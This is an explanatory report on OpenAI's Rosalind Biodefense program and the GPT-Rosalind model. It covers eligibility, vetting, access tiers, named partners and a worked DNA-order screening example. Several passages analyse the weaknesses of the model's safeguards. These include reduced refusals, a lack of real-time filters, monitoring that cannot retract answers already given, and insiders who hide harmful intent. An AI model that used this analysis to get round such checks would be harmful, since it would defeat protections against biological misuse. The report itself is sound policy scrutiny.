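# OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program, from its May 2026 launch to December 2026

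## What OpenAI announced, and when

Rosalind Biodefense is an OpenAI program that gives approved outside developers free use of GPT-Rosalind, the company's AI model for life-sciences research. The developers use the model to build defenses against biological threats, such as software that detects outbreaks early or checks orders for custom DNA. OpenAI announced the program on May 29, 2026, in a post titled *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. In the same post, it opened GPT-Rosalind to selected U.S. government and allied partners working on public health and biodefense.

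OpenAI announced the program in May 2026, and Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, covered both parts of the announcement the same day for the trade magazine R&D World. OpenAI had added no update note to its post by September, and the post still carried the May date in mid-November. No dated OpenAI post announces a November expansion of the program. The company did publish a biology paper that month, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, but it concerns OpenAI's general-purpose models.

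### The model

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind on April 16, 2026, about six weeks before the program launched (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). It named the model after Rosalind Franklin, the British chemist whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. GPT-Rosalind is a close relative of the models behind ChatGPT. It is a "reasoning model", which roughly means that it works through a problem in steps before answering. Scientists can give it data files along with a question. OpenAI tuned it for chemistry, genomics and protein engineering, and for operating the databases and software that biologists use.

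OpenAI says a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years in the United States to get from the choice of a biological target to regulatory approval. It wants the model to shorten the early stage, where much of the work consists of reading papers, querying databases and deciding which experiment to run next. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted at the launch that only a few AI-designed or AI-discovered drugs had reached clinical trials, and that no fully AI-designed or AI-discovered drug had got through phase 3, the large trials that usually come last before approval.

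The first customers OpenAI named were the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, and the Allen Institute, which does basic research in biology. So GPT-Rosalind began as a product for pharmaceutical and academic science, and biodefense came later.

OpenAI has never offered the model to the general public. From the first day, it gave access only to organizations it had reviewed, an arrangement it calls trusted access, and at first only to business customers in the United States. Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life-sciences product, told reporters that the aim was to get as much use out of the model as possible while limiting the potential for misuse. The restriction applies only to the specialized model. The day it released the model, OpenAI also released a free plugin that anyone can use to connect its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific tools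 and data sources.

### Biodefense and dual use

OpenAI uses "biodefense" to mean more than defense against germ warfare. Its June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, counts three things as biological threats: natural outbreaks, accidental releases, and deliberate misuse of biological agents or of the information that enables it. These threats may harm people, farming or ecosystems.

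The program started during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, which the World Health Organization had declared a public health emergency on May 17. The strain, Bundibugyo, had no licensed vaccine. OpenAI's definition of biodefense includes work on such a vaccine, even though the outbreak was natural. This broad definition is practical because a health agency needs much the same surveillance, tests and vaccines whether a pathogen came from a bat, a laboratory leak or a terrorist. It also means that a project in the program may have little to do with weapons or AI misuse.

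Azra Ghani, a professor of infectious disease epidemiology at Imperial College London, describes a similar range of causes in *Rising biosecurity threats make shared science and technology critical for pandemic preparedness*. She lists climate change, habitat loss, conflict and drug-resistant microbes among the drivers of biological risk. She also includes artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, because they make it easier to design and perhaps produce harmful agents. She writes that science and technology also provide new tools for detecting and countering those agents.

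Specialists call this dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can protect people or hurt them. When an experiment fails, a vaccine researcher wants to know which step went wrong, and so would someone trying to grow a pathogen for an attack. Advice good enough to fix the researcher's experiment may well help the attacker too.

OpenAI's own choice of tests illustrates how hard it is to separate the model's benefits from its risks. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports on the tests and safeguards of the version released in June, lists results on a test of help with real laboratory procedures among the model's benefits. A few pages later, it includes a test of finding and fixing errors in laboratory procedures among the measures of risk. Similarly, OpenAI advertised in April how well GPT-Rosalind predicted what a given RNA sequence would do, then wrote in June that offensive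 capabilities likely depend on expert knowledge of how a sequence determines function.

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it did train the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. Makers of general chatbots usually handle dual use by training the model to decline risky questions, which hinders legitimate scientists because their questions often look just like the risky ones. Since GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses less, its main safeguard is OpenAI's decision about who can use it. If OpenAI gives access to the wrong person, there is less protection left than with an ordinary chatbot.

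Concern about the biological risks of AI predates the program. When GPT-Rosalind came out in April 2026, Axios reported that more than 100 scientists from several countries had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train such systems. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first model OpenAI treated as a serious biological risk, rating it "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework. The company uses this policy to measure severe risks from its models and decide what safeguards they need.

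### The two steps of May 29

The first step was the program itself, in which OpenAI undertook to sponsor the use of GPT-Rosalind by developers it trusts and to give them "launch support", a phrase it did not define. According to OpenAI's application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, sponsorship means free use of the API, which lets a developer's own software send questions to the model and receive answers. A team can apply with a tool it has already built or a plan for a new one.

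Eligible work includes computer models of how a disease spreads, early detection, screening, and the development of medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests). It also includes non-pharmaceutical interventions, such as better masks and cleaner indoor air, which reduce transmission without medicine. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds screening systems for companies that make DNA to order. OpenAI said it wanted the program to produce working tools as well as faster research, and it took applications from anywhere in the world.

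In the second step, OpenAI extended trusted access to selected U.S. government and allied partners with approved missions in public health or biodefense, for work such as outbreak planning, early-warning systems and countermeasure development. In this part of the announcement, it named Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development. Only Livermore is a government laboratory, so "government partners" is a loose label.

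OpenAI also offered the two groups different terms, promising sponsorship to the developers and access to the government partners. It did not mention a price for the government partners' access.

OpenAI told Buntz, on background, that it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies on the approach and was moving to bring in public health agencies. It did not name the agencies. Buntz also noted that a little over a week before the announcement, President Trump had postponed an executive order hours before he was due to sign it. The order would have set up a government process for reviewing the most powerful AI models before release. Without that process, Buntz wrote, OpenAI was setting its own terms for early government access in biology. Trump's fiscal 2027 budget request also proposed cutting $356 million from the federal office for strategic preparedness and response and ending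 its hospital program, while sparing countermeasure work and the national stockpile.

OpenAI calls the policy behind both steps "defensive acceleration", which it defines in the announcement as making sure that the most advanced AI capabilities "meaningfully advantage the people building society's defenses". Its reasoning, given partly in the announcement and partly in the June action plan, is roughly that AI models are getting better at biology and these abilities will keep spreading. OpenAI expects that less responsible people will sooner or later be able to use something similar for harm. It concludes that trusted partners should build the strongest defensive applications first, and that they need early access to strong models, with safeguards, to do so.

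OpenAI accepts that AI adds to the danger, but argues that society can use it to gain resilience faster than the danger grows, provided that defenders get a head start. The company does not present AI as sufficient. It says in the action plan that biology is physical and that progress depends on laboratories, factories, clinics and public trust. A model may suggest a vaccine candidate in an afternoon, but somebody still has to make the vaccine and test it in people. OpenAI therefore wants better DNA screening and sturdier supply chains alongside the AI tools.

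In the plan, OpenAI also writes that its work should be judged by outcomes such as faster scientific response, more effective countermeasures and earlier warning, and not only by better models or new programs.

### What followed

OpenAI kept adding to the Rosalind line through the summer and autumn of 2026:

- June 3: OpenAI published the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a new version that it trained from its general model GPT-5.5.
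- June 4: OpenAI released the biodefense action plan, which places the program within a longer agenda.
- August 28: OpenAI introduced Rosalind Workbench, software that connects the model with specialized scientific tools. Scientists can download it from OpenAI's *GPT‑Rosalind* page or open it in Codex, the company's coding agent.
- September 11: OpenAI ended the "research preview", its label for the trial period, and announced published prices from October 5.
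- October 15: In OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* the company launched the Rosalind Academic Plan, which gives eligible academic laboratories sponsored access.
- October 20: OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, a startup that makes AI agents to help drug companies manage development, as Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*.
- October 30: The company published OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), its safety report on the next version of the model.

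Only the action plan is specifically about biodefense. The other entries are mostly routine business for a software product whose main customers are drug companies and research institutes. The only reason OpenAI gave for buying Orchestra was to get medicines to patients sooner. By then it was using "Rosalind" as the name for a set of models and tools that includes the Rosalind Biodefense program, so news about Rosalind often doesn't concern the program.

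Some of the product news also affects the program's participants. OpenAI first limited the model to customers in the United States, then opened it to eligible organizations worldwide with the June version, as announced in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. Rosalind Biodefense had been taking applications from every country since May 29, so foreign teams with biodefense projects could briefly apply when foreign drug companies could not. Outsiders can use the October price list to see what the sponsorship is worth. Since the Academic Plan began, university groups that study epidemics have had two possible routes to sponsored use, because the biodefense program is also open to academic teams.

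The new versions also make the evidence harder to interpret, because "GPT-Rosalind" has referred to at least three models: the original from April, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 from June and GPT-Rosalind-6 from the end of October. GPT-Rosalind-6 was the newest with a safety report listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page by late November. OpenAI promised in September that eligible organizations would get the latest version as it came out. It had quoted partners on May 29, five days before it published the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, so their remarks can't be treated as assessments of the later models.

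## Who can use the model, and under what controls

People who work on biodefense can get access to GPT-Rosalind in two ways. A developer can apply to Rosalind Biodefense and ask OpenAI to sponsor a project, while a government body or allied partner can request access for an approved mission. OpenAI has published rules for both routes in its application page, the June system card, the biodefense action plan and some help pages. These documents are good evidence of what OpenAI intends and what it asks of applicants, but not of how its staff apply the rules, about which OpenAI has released very little.

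### How a developer applies

OpenAI accepts applications to Rosalind Biodefense from academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated teams, and from small to midsized companies. It also lists "other qualified research teams", which might include a large drug company, but OpenAI clearly had smaller groups in mind. It wants tools for jobs like outbreak detection and DNA screening, as well as projects in which AI could make defensive research faster or better. Its examples of such projects include summarizing the scientific literature, combining datasets in different formats, running simulations and helping to design laboratory protocols.

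OpenAI asks each team to explain what problem it is tackling, why AI is useful for it and what success would look like. The team also submits a timetable and a rough budget, including what it could accomplish at different levels of funding. OpenAI has offered free use of the API and unspecified "launch support" but hasn't mentioned cash grants, so "funding" may just mean amounts of model use.

The form has room for nine answers of up to 2,500 characters (roughly 400 words) each: six about the project, two under "Responsible Use & Biosecurity", and one under "Security & Access Controls". So a team can describe its security arrangements in a few paragraphs, at least at this stage.

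OpenAI reviews proposals as they come in and contacts the teams that qualify. It doesn't give the other teams detailed feedback, citing the number of applications, but they can revise and resubmit their proposals.

OpenAI also expects teams to license or distribute their work for the greatest public benefit, and gives priority to applicants with a clear plan for doing so. That is easy to agree with for an epidemic model, but harder for a DNA screening tool, because an attacker could use a full description of what the tool catches to work out what it misses. OpenAI makes no exception for such cases in its paragraph on sharing. Perhaps its reviewers deal with them through the biosecurity questions.

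The vetting goes beyond the form. According to the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card, OpenAI reviews whether each applicant has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, suitable governance and the ability to control who uses it before granting access. For applicants outside government, it also verifies the business and runs compliance checks, partly to catch fraudulent applicants. It makes no exception for sponsored developers.

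A July copy of *Request access*, OpenAI's general request form for institutions, gives a better idea of what "suitable governance" means. OpenAI asks for a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who is accountable for safety. Whoever submits the form must certify that the answers are accurate and then pass an identity check with a government ID. A company the size of Moderna presumably has all of this already, but a five-person biosecurity nonprofit may have to set it up from scratch. OpenAI hasn't said whether it asks less of small teams in the biodefense program.

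Developers admitted to the program may still be limited in what they can offer customers. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says organizations may use the API only for internal research tools, workflows and applications. They may not build it into products for customers or give outsiders access to the model through their own services. But OpenAI set up Rosalind Biodefense to produce working tools, and Fourth Eon, an early participant, builds screening systems for other companies to use. If the general rule applies to Fourth Eon, the company can use GPT-Rosalind to develop its screening software but can't sell a service that sends each customer's DNA order to the model. OpenAI may have agreed to different terms with the program's developers, but it hasn't published any.

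### How a government partner gets access

Government partners request access to the model instead of applying for sponsorship. OpenAI calls this route "Government Trusted Access" in its action plan and describes it in one paragraph. The work must be "bounded", which seems to mean a defined task with limits, and only authorized users may use the model. OpenAI also promises strong data protections, expert review of scientific outputs, and safeguards that depend on how sensitive the work is.

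The approved missions are fairly broad. OpenAI's system card lists biosecurity, biosafety, public-health preparedness and biodefense. An agency might use the model to plan for an outbreak, speed up vaccine research, or carry out "biological threat assessment", which means working out how dangerous a pathogen or technique could be. Threat assessment is probably the most sensitive of these uses, because an analyst studying what an attacker could do has to ask many of the questions an attacker would ask.

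OpenAI doesn't specify who carries out the expert review. Elsewhere in the plan, OpenAI writes that it will favor projects whose expert partners can validate the model's outputs, so the reviewers are most likely the partner's own scientists. If so, they mainly guard against the model being wrong. Checking whether a proposed antibody would bind to its target, for example, does little to stop a colleague from misusing the model.

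It's also unclear which checks apply to some of the partners. OpenAI requires business verification only from applicants outside government, and of the three partners it named in May, only Lawrence Livermore is a government laboratory. The uncertainty may matter little for the other two, which are well known, but it would matter more if OpenAI extended the route to lesser-known contractors or organizations abroad. OpenAI said in May that it expected to keep expanding how government partners use the model.

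### The four safeguards

OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the version released in June, describes four kinds of safeguard. They apply to both biodefense users and drug companies.

The first is the vetting of organizations. OpenAI approves each organization, which then decides which employees may use the model, within OpenAI's rules. Only people with a legitimate need should have access, and only as much as their job requires. The organization must also train new users and guard against misuse by insiders.

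OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious requests for help with biological weapons, as GPT-5.5 does. The model also keeps refusing the hacking requests that GPT-5.5 refuses, such as requests to deploy malware or steal passwords.

OpenAI then monitors what customers do. It uses automated classifiers (programs that flag suspicious text), warning signs from accounts and organizations, and information from customers. Specialists review high-risk activity "where available". OpenAI looks for signs of weapons work and for use that doesn't fit the approved purpose. For example, a team that got the model to study air filters might attract attention if it started asking about toxins. OpenAI can respond by asking for an explanation, increasing monitoring, or narrowing or revoking the team's access.

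The fourth safeguard is a contractual requirement that customers maintain security controls, such as strong identity checks at login and a process for removing people who no longer need the model. On its help page, OpenAI tells owners of large company workspaces to leave the model switched off for ordinary members and create a special role for approved users. It also warns that a person with several roles gets access if any of them switches the model on, even if another switches it off. The customer therefore has to check every role a person holds, and a careless customer could let the wrong employee in even if OpenAI made no mistake.

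OpenAI gave up some protection to make the model more useful. It trained the model to refuse less and decided not to give it the automated monitors that block unsafe answers from its more widely available models in real time. OpenAI therefore calls trusted access "the primary safeguard".

If a virologist at an approved laboratory asks why her cell cultures keep dying after she infects them, an ordinary chatbot might refuse, or a filter might interrupt its answer. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 should help her. But the model also has no obvious reason to refuse a colleague of hers who asks the same question for a harmful purpose without revealing it. A classifier may flag the exchange, and OpenAI may eventually end his access, but by then he will have read the answer. This kind of monitoring can stop a long project partway through and may deter people who know about it, but it can't take back information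 the model has already given.

Monitoring also works only if OpenAI can see what people are doing. OpenAI acknowledges that its review process depends on how the customer has set up the model and what information is available to OpenAI. Some business customers use Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store their questions and answers. OpenAI notes on its help page that approval for GPT-Rosalind doesn't automatically turn this on. But a national laboratory with sensitive data might want something similar, and OpenAI has promised its government partners strong data protection. The more privacy a customer has, the less OpenAI can probably review afterwards, which again makes the vetting more important.

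OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approved the plan and found that it sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Based on hazard tests, the company rated the model "High" for biological and chemical risk, below the top level, "Critical". Critics and supporters disagree about whether OpenAI can rely so heavily on vetting.

### The action plan

In its June action plan, OpenAI describes Rosalind Biodefense as one early part of a longer effort that consists of five actions:

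1. Give trusted defenders access to advanced biology models. OpenAI writes that participants in Rosalind Biodefense will be able to use "future life-sciences models" as well as GPT-Rosalind.
2. Speed up research on medical countermeasures. OpenAI asks governments to name the threats that matter most, pay for testing and strengthen manufacturing.
3. Build early-warning systems. These might sequence all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, or look for unusual patterns across clinical, farm and environmental data.
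4. Improve diagnostics, preparedness and response. OpenAI suggests trying out AI tools in emergency exercises, with clear measures of whether readiness improves.
5. Measure the effects, both good and bad. OpenAI promises tests of risk, trials with experts and measurements of real-world impact, and says it will publish general findings when they don't give away dangerous information.

The plan has no budget, deadlines or numerical targets, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had failed to carry it out. Its fifth action is the most useful for judging the program. In it, OpenAI writes that good measurement should "distinguish promising demonstrations from validated progress" and says it will continue to support independent evaluations by biosecurity organizations and government AI institutes.

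OpenAI's approved uses exclude "dangerous gain-of-function research", including designing, planning, optimizing or troubleshooting it. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The dangerous kind makes a pathogen more harmful, for instance by helping it spread more easily or evade a vaccine. Some virologists do such work to learn which natural strains could cause the next pandemic, so the exclusion affects scientists with peaceful aims too. It appears in a footnote to OpenAI's passage on early-warning systems, but the wording covers approved uses in general.

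OpenAI takes the definition from Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order suspended federally funded research of this kind and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new oversight policy. The office missed the September 2025 deadline, and OpenAI was still citing the order in June 2026. The footnote also covers "any successor U.S. government framework", so if the government replaces its definition, the exclusion will follow the new one. OpenAI's exclusion isn't limited to federally funded research, so on a plain reading it also applies to a privately funded team in Europe.

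How OpenAI enforces the exclusion is less clear. The company trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to refuse malicious requests for help with weapons, but a virologist with a research grant and no malicious intent could well get a helpful answer if she asks why a mutated virus failed to grow. OpenAI would have to catch the problem by reviewing her project beforehand or monitoring her use of the model afterwards.

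### What had changed by December

Most of the changes after May applied to GPT-Rosalind as a whole. In June, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organizations worldwide and began offering an OpenAI-managed workspace to those without an Enterprise account, its contract for large customers. The workspace probably helped smaller research groups.

The model became generally available when OpenAI ended the trial period in September, but organizations still had to pass the review. Published prices took effect on October 5. The rate depends on which version an organization uses, and the organization has to acknowledge the pricing before OpenAI switches the model on.

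By late November, OpenAI had also split access to the model into two tiers, Discovery and Research. OpenAI describes Discovery as suited to everyday scientific work, such as reading papers, analyzing data and planning experiments. Research is for "frontier biological work", and an organization with Discovery approval must pass a further review to use it. Only a limited set of organizations in the Research tier can use the newest model. OpenAI calls this model GPT-6 Rosalind Research on the help page, and it appears to be the one called GPT-Rosalind-6 in the October safety report.

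The table sets out the main routes to GPT-Rosalind as they stood in late November.

| Route | Who can apply | What they get | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams worldwide with a defensive project | API use and launch support; OpenAI hasn't specified a tier | Free |
| Government pathway | Selected U.S. government and allied partners with approved missions | GPT-Rosalind; OpenAI hasn't specified a tier | No published terms |
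| Discovery | Eligible organizations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | GPT-Rosalind-5.5, with stricter monitoring than in Research | Published rates |
| Research | Organizations that pass the review for this tier | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and, for a limited set, GPT-Rosalind-6 | Published rates, which differ for GPT-Rosalind-6 |
| Academic Plan | Laboratories at U.S. universities | Seats in a shared workspace, without API use | Free |

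OpenAI promised in September that all eligible organizations would continue to get the latest Rosalind models. But under the tiers, an organization with only Discovery approval doesn't get GPT-Rosalind-6. Few customers would have read the September note as allowing this, though OpenAI might say that such an organization isn't "eligible" for the model.

OpenAI changed the safeguards along with the tiers. In June it described a single set of controls for everyone who used GPT-Rosalind-5.5. By late November, each tier had its own biological safeguards, and OpenAI applied the stricter monitoring to Discovery, the tier for less sensitive work. OpenAI may examine Research customers more closely before letting them in and then monitor them less, which would explain the difference. That would be the same trade it made in June, now mostly for the customers it trusts most.

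OpenAI's October addendum still lists trust-based access first among the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-6. The next part of the safeguards section was titled "Model-level boundaries against harmful biological and cyber assistance" in June, and OpenAI renamed it "Model behavior and system safeguards" in October. The new title would fit controls that operate outside the model, such as filters on its answers, but the change is weak evidence that OpenAI added any. OpenAI also introduced the model to large company workspaces with a two-week preview, during which it stays off unless an administrator turns it on, even if the company already has approval for the Research tier.

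The Academic Plan, which OpenAI announced on October 15, is separate from the biodefense program. It offers a laboratory up to 30 free seats for 12 months (Sina Finance, 2026). The head of the laboratory or a designated lead has to apply, and approval doesn't extend to the rest of the university. Laboratories in Kenya or Brazil can't use the plan. An American epidemiologist who only wants help analyzing data could use it, but it doesn't include the API, so one who is building an automated warning system would be better off applying to Rosalind Biodefense.

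Vetted organizations can apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to use its general-purpose models for biology. OpenAI directs those that need its most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind instead. A biodefense team that can't get GPT-Rosalind may therefore still have an option beyond a public chatbot.

The June expansion and the October prices made no announced difference to Rosalind Biodefense's terms, because the program was already free and open to applicants worldwide in May. OpenAI's November product page, *Rosalind*, still listed the program among the company's activities, with early detection, diagnostics and medical countermeasures among the focus areas. It is unclear which model participants now get. In the action plan, OpenAI promised them future models, but its help page on who can use GPT-Rosalind-6 doesn't mention the program.

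### What OpenAI has not disclosed

As of early December, OpenAI had not published how many teams had applied to Rosalind Biodefense, or how many it had approved or turned down. It hadn't given figures for the government pathway either. Its remark about the quantity of applications suggests there were more than a few, but there could have been dozens or thousands.

These figures matter because OpenAI relies heavily on vetting, and its published rules would look the same whether it approved nine applicants in ten or one in a hundred. A low approval rate wouldn't prove that the reviewers chose well, since they might have rejected good teams over missing paperwork. But with the figures, outsiders could at least start to ask sensible questions about the vetting.

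OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how often it has restricted or revoked a customer's access. Even a count of zero would be hard to interpret without knowing how much activity OpenAI's specialists had reviewed, because it could mean that every customer behaved well or that the monitoring missed the ones who didn't.

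## What the partners said and what they have reported

On launch day, OpenAI included Fourth Eon Biosecurity in what it called a first set of developers, whose work ranged from preventing outbreaks to developing countermeasures. OpenAI's three named partners on the government pathway were Lawrence Livermore, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI).

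General searches for the program up to early December found no measured results from any partner. A partner may have published something without mentioning the program, and laboratories that do defense work keep some of that work private. Most of the public record is what the partners said, or what OpenAI said about them, on May 29. The table sorts those statements. It includes SecureDNA because two news outlets named it as a user.

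| Organization | Where the model would help | Who described the work | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Eon | Assessing DNA orders | Its chief scientist | Plan to test |
| SecureDNA | Assessing DNA orders | Two news outlets | Secondhand report of use |
| Livermore | Finding better drug and vaccine candidates | A program director | Early exploration under way |
| APL | Picking out useful mutant enzymes | OpenAI | Plan to integrate |
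| CEPI | Vaccine development, with no task specified | OpenAI | Access, with no reported use |

### Screening DNA orders

A biologist who needs a gene can order it instead of extracting it from a living thing. She sends its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, to a company that builds the DNA and mails it to her. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, from the U.S. standards agency NIST, calls the technology fundamental to American biotechnology but warns that people could misuse it, deliberately or by accident.

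Companies can reduce that risk by checking each order and the customer's identity before they make anything. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls synthetic DNA and its chemical relatives an outstanding "chokepoint" for governing biotechnology. Someone who has found a dangerous sequence online still needs the physical material, and a synthesis company can refuse to supply it.

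The older way to check an order is to search a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. The software flags the order if part of it is similar enough to an entry. This is fast, and a reviewer can easily see why the software flagged it. But this method causes false alarms, because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless ones. It also doesn't help much with a sequence that nobody has seen before.

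Fourth Eon wants to screen DNA by function, meaning by what it would do. Many genes are instructions for making a protein, and proteins with rather different sequences can do the same job. A function-based system might look at the protein's predicted shape or at the parts that carry out its chemistry. In principle, it could catch a harmful new design and clear a harmless gene that is related to harmful ones. But biologists don't know what many genes do, so the system has to make predictions, and some of them will be wrong.

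Gary Abel, Fourth Eon's co-founder and chief scientist, said in OpenAI's announcement that the company was "excited to test" GPT-Rosalind in systems that analyze sequences and write detailed threat assessments. The model might therefore help decide which orders to flag, or only explain the flags to a human. Explaining flags seems like the easier place to start, because a large reasoning model is slower and more expensive than a database search, and most orders are harmless.

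Some of the coverage went further than Abel, who described a test that Fourth Eon was looking forward to. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reported that Fourth Eon and SecureDNA "are using" the model for DNA screening. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness*, which the outlet says it drafted with help from generative AI, used almost the same sentence. The two reports may well share an origin. Abel's own words are better evidence about Fourth Eon.

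SecureDNA is a nonprofit that offers free screening software to DNA companies, so it would be a natural participant. The AI Track doesn't quote anyone from SecureDNA or explain what it does with the model. It's reasonable to think that SecureDNA had access in May, but the two news reports don't establish that its screening relied on GPT-Rosalind.

### An order from start to finish

Suppose a university laboratory studies how soil bacteria break down dead leaves. It orders a gene that one of these bacteria uses to make an amino acid, a building block of proteins. The gene has nothing to do with disease.

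The DNA company's software compares the order with its list and finds a strong match, because the soil bacterium has a dangerous relative that makes the same amino acid with nearly the same gene. The software puts the order on hold and sends it to a human reviewer.

Without further help, the reviewer has to find out what the gene does, whether harmless species also carry it, and whether anyone has linked it to illness. A model like GPT-Rosalind could search the databases and the literature, then write a page explaining that the gene codes for a routine enzyme, that many harmless bacteria have close copies, and that the match reflects common ancestry. Ideally, it would also list its sources and state what it couldn't determine.

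The reviewer checks the page against a couple of the sources, then separately checks the customer. The laboratory exists, its published work fits the order, and the delivery address belongs to the university. She releases the order and records why.

If the assessment had left the gene's function unclear, she would have kept the order on hold and asked the laboratory why it wanted the gene. A good answer might have settled the matter. Otherwise, she could have taken it to a more senior colleague or declined the order.

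In a hypothetical example, a company that receives 10,000 orders a month and flags 2 percent of them has 200 to review. At half an hour each, that takes 100 hours. If the model's page saves ten minutes per review, the company gets back about 33 hours a month, which it can spend on the few worrying orders.

But the same page could do harm if it were wrong. A reviewer with 40 orders waiting may stop checking the sources after the first hundred assessments turn out fine. If a page then confidently but wrongly described a gene as harmless, she might release an order she would have stopped on her own. So time saved is a poor measure of success unless someone also counts the mistakes.

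Better software also has no effect at a company that doesn't screen, so even an excellent tool from Fourth Eon might not affect the supplier that an attacker would choose. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 percent of the companies that supply synthetic DNA, or desktop machines for making it, to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes how U.S. screening began as a voluntary industry practice and moved toward government rules. According to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the executive branch has designed a workable system for federally funded science, but Congress would have to extend it to everyone else.

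Hopkins recommends expanding the U.S. industry of outside screening firms, which would help companies like Fourth Eon find customers. She also wants policy to build on NIST's benchmarks for what screening systems can do. Those benchmarks could give Fourth Eon a test it didn't write itself.

### Livermore's design loop

Lawrence Livermore's project concerns medical countermeasures. The laboratory already combines AI, supercomputers, simulations and laboratory tests to design and evaluate possible treatments, and it began this work without GPT-Rosalind.

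An antibody is a protein that can bind to a virus and block it. If the virus mutates, an existing antibody drug may stop binding, and scientists want to change the antibody so that it binds again. Design software generates thousands of versions with small changes, and a supercomputer estimates how tightly each would bind. The laboratory makes a few dozen of the best ones and measures how tightly they actually bind. Scientists use those measurements to guide the next round of designs.

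Shankar Sundaram, who directs Livermore's Bioresilience Incubator, said his team was examining whether advanced AI tools could help it interpret data, identify stronger candidates and connect the stages more efficiently. A reasoning model could help between simulations, for example by finding an old paper in which a similar change made an antibody clump together, or by finding something that most of the last round's failures had in common. It probably wouldn't replace the simulations themselves.

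How much this would help depends on whether the model shortens each round or makes some rounds unnecessary. In a hypothetical project with three eight-week rounds, saving two days of reading per round would shorten the project by six days, while eliminating one round would save eight weeks. Sundaram's hope of identifying "stronger candidates" is therefore the more valuable one, but it is also harder to demonstrate because no one can observe a round that was avoided.

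The word "examining" suggests that some work had started by May, which would put Livermore a little ahead of the partners that had only announced plans. R&D World reported that the laboratory "is pairing the model with its supercomputing and simulation work". Sundaram was more cautious, saying the combined efforts "may help" strengthen the scientific basis for biodefense. He mentioned the collaboration with OpenAI but didn't name GPT-Rosalind or describe a candidate the model had helped find.

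### Mutant enzymes at APL

APL has the most specific project of the government partners. According to OpenAI, the laboratory plans to build GPT-Rosalind into a protein-engineering platform to screen mutant enzymes faster. "Screening" here means searching through many versions of a protein for a good one, not checking DNA orders.

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. An enzyme that breaks down a poison, for example, might make a useful treatment if it worked faster or lasted longer in the blood. Engineers look for improvements by swapping the enzyme's amino acids and testing the mutants.

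An enzyme has too many possible mutants for a laboratory to test them all. There are 20 standard amino acids, so an enzyme 300 amino acids long has 300 × 19 = 5,700 versions with a single swap. With two swaps, it has about 16 million, because there are 44,850 pairs of positions and 19 × 19 choices for each pair. A laboratory can test perhaps thousands of these and has to guess which ones.

GPT-Rosalind could help with the guess by using research on the enzyme's family to rule out positions where a swap would probably break the enzyme, or by running a specialized protein program and interpreting its scores. The laboratory would then make fewer mutants, or get better ones from the same number. OpenAI hasn't said which of these uses APL has in mind.

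It named three uses for the platform: therapeutics, countermeasures and the "characterization" of emerging biological threats. Characterization presumably includes working out what an unfamiliar enzyme does and how dangerous it might be, which is more sensitive work than improving a drug, even if much of the software is the same.

All of this is a plan, and OpenAI's announcement describes it without quoting anyone from APL. The project would be fairly easy to evaluate, which fits the preference in OpenAI's June action plan for projects "bounded enough to evaluate". APL could use the model and its own existing software to choose 100 mutants each of the same enzyme. Its scientists could then test all 200 without knowing which system had picked each one. If 12 of the model's choices beat the original enzyme and only five of the software's did, that would be an interesting result, though APL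 would want to repeat the test with other enzymes before relying on it.

### CEPI and the Ebola outbreak

CEPI aims, through its 100 Days Mission, to have safe, effective and accessible vaccines within 100 days of the identification of a new pandemic threat, according to The AI Track. This means a vaccine should be ready for initial authorization and manufacturing at scale by then. Britain gave emergency authorization to the first widely used Covid-19 vaccine nearly eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was extraordinarily fast by earlier standards.

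To meet the 100-day goal, CEPI and its partners have to do much of the work before an outbreak. They can study whole families of viruses, prepare vaccine designs that need only small changes, and arrange trials and factories. An AI model could help study the viruses and design the vaccines, but the trials would still take time.

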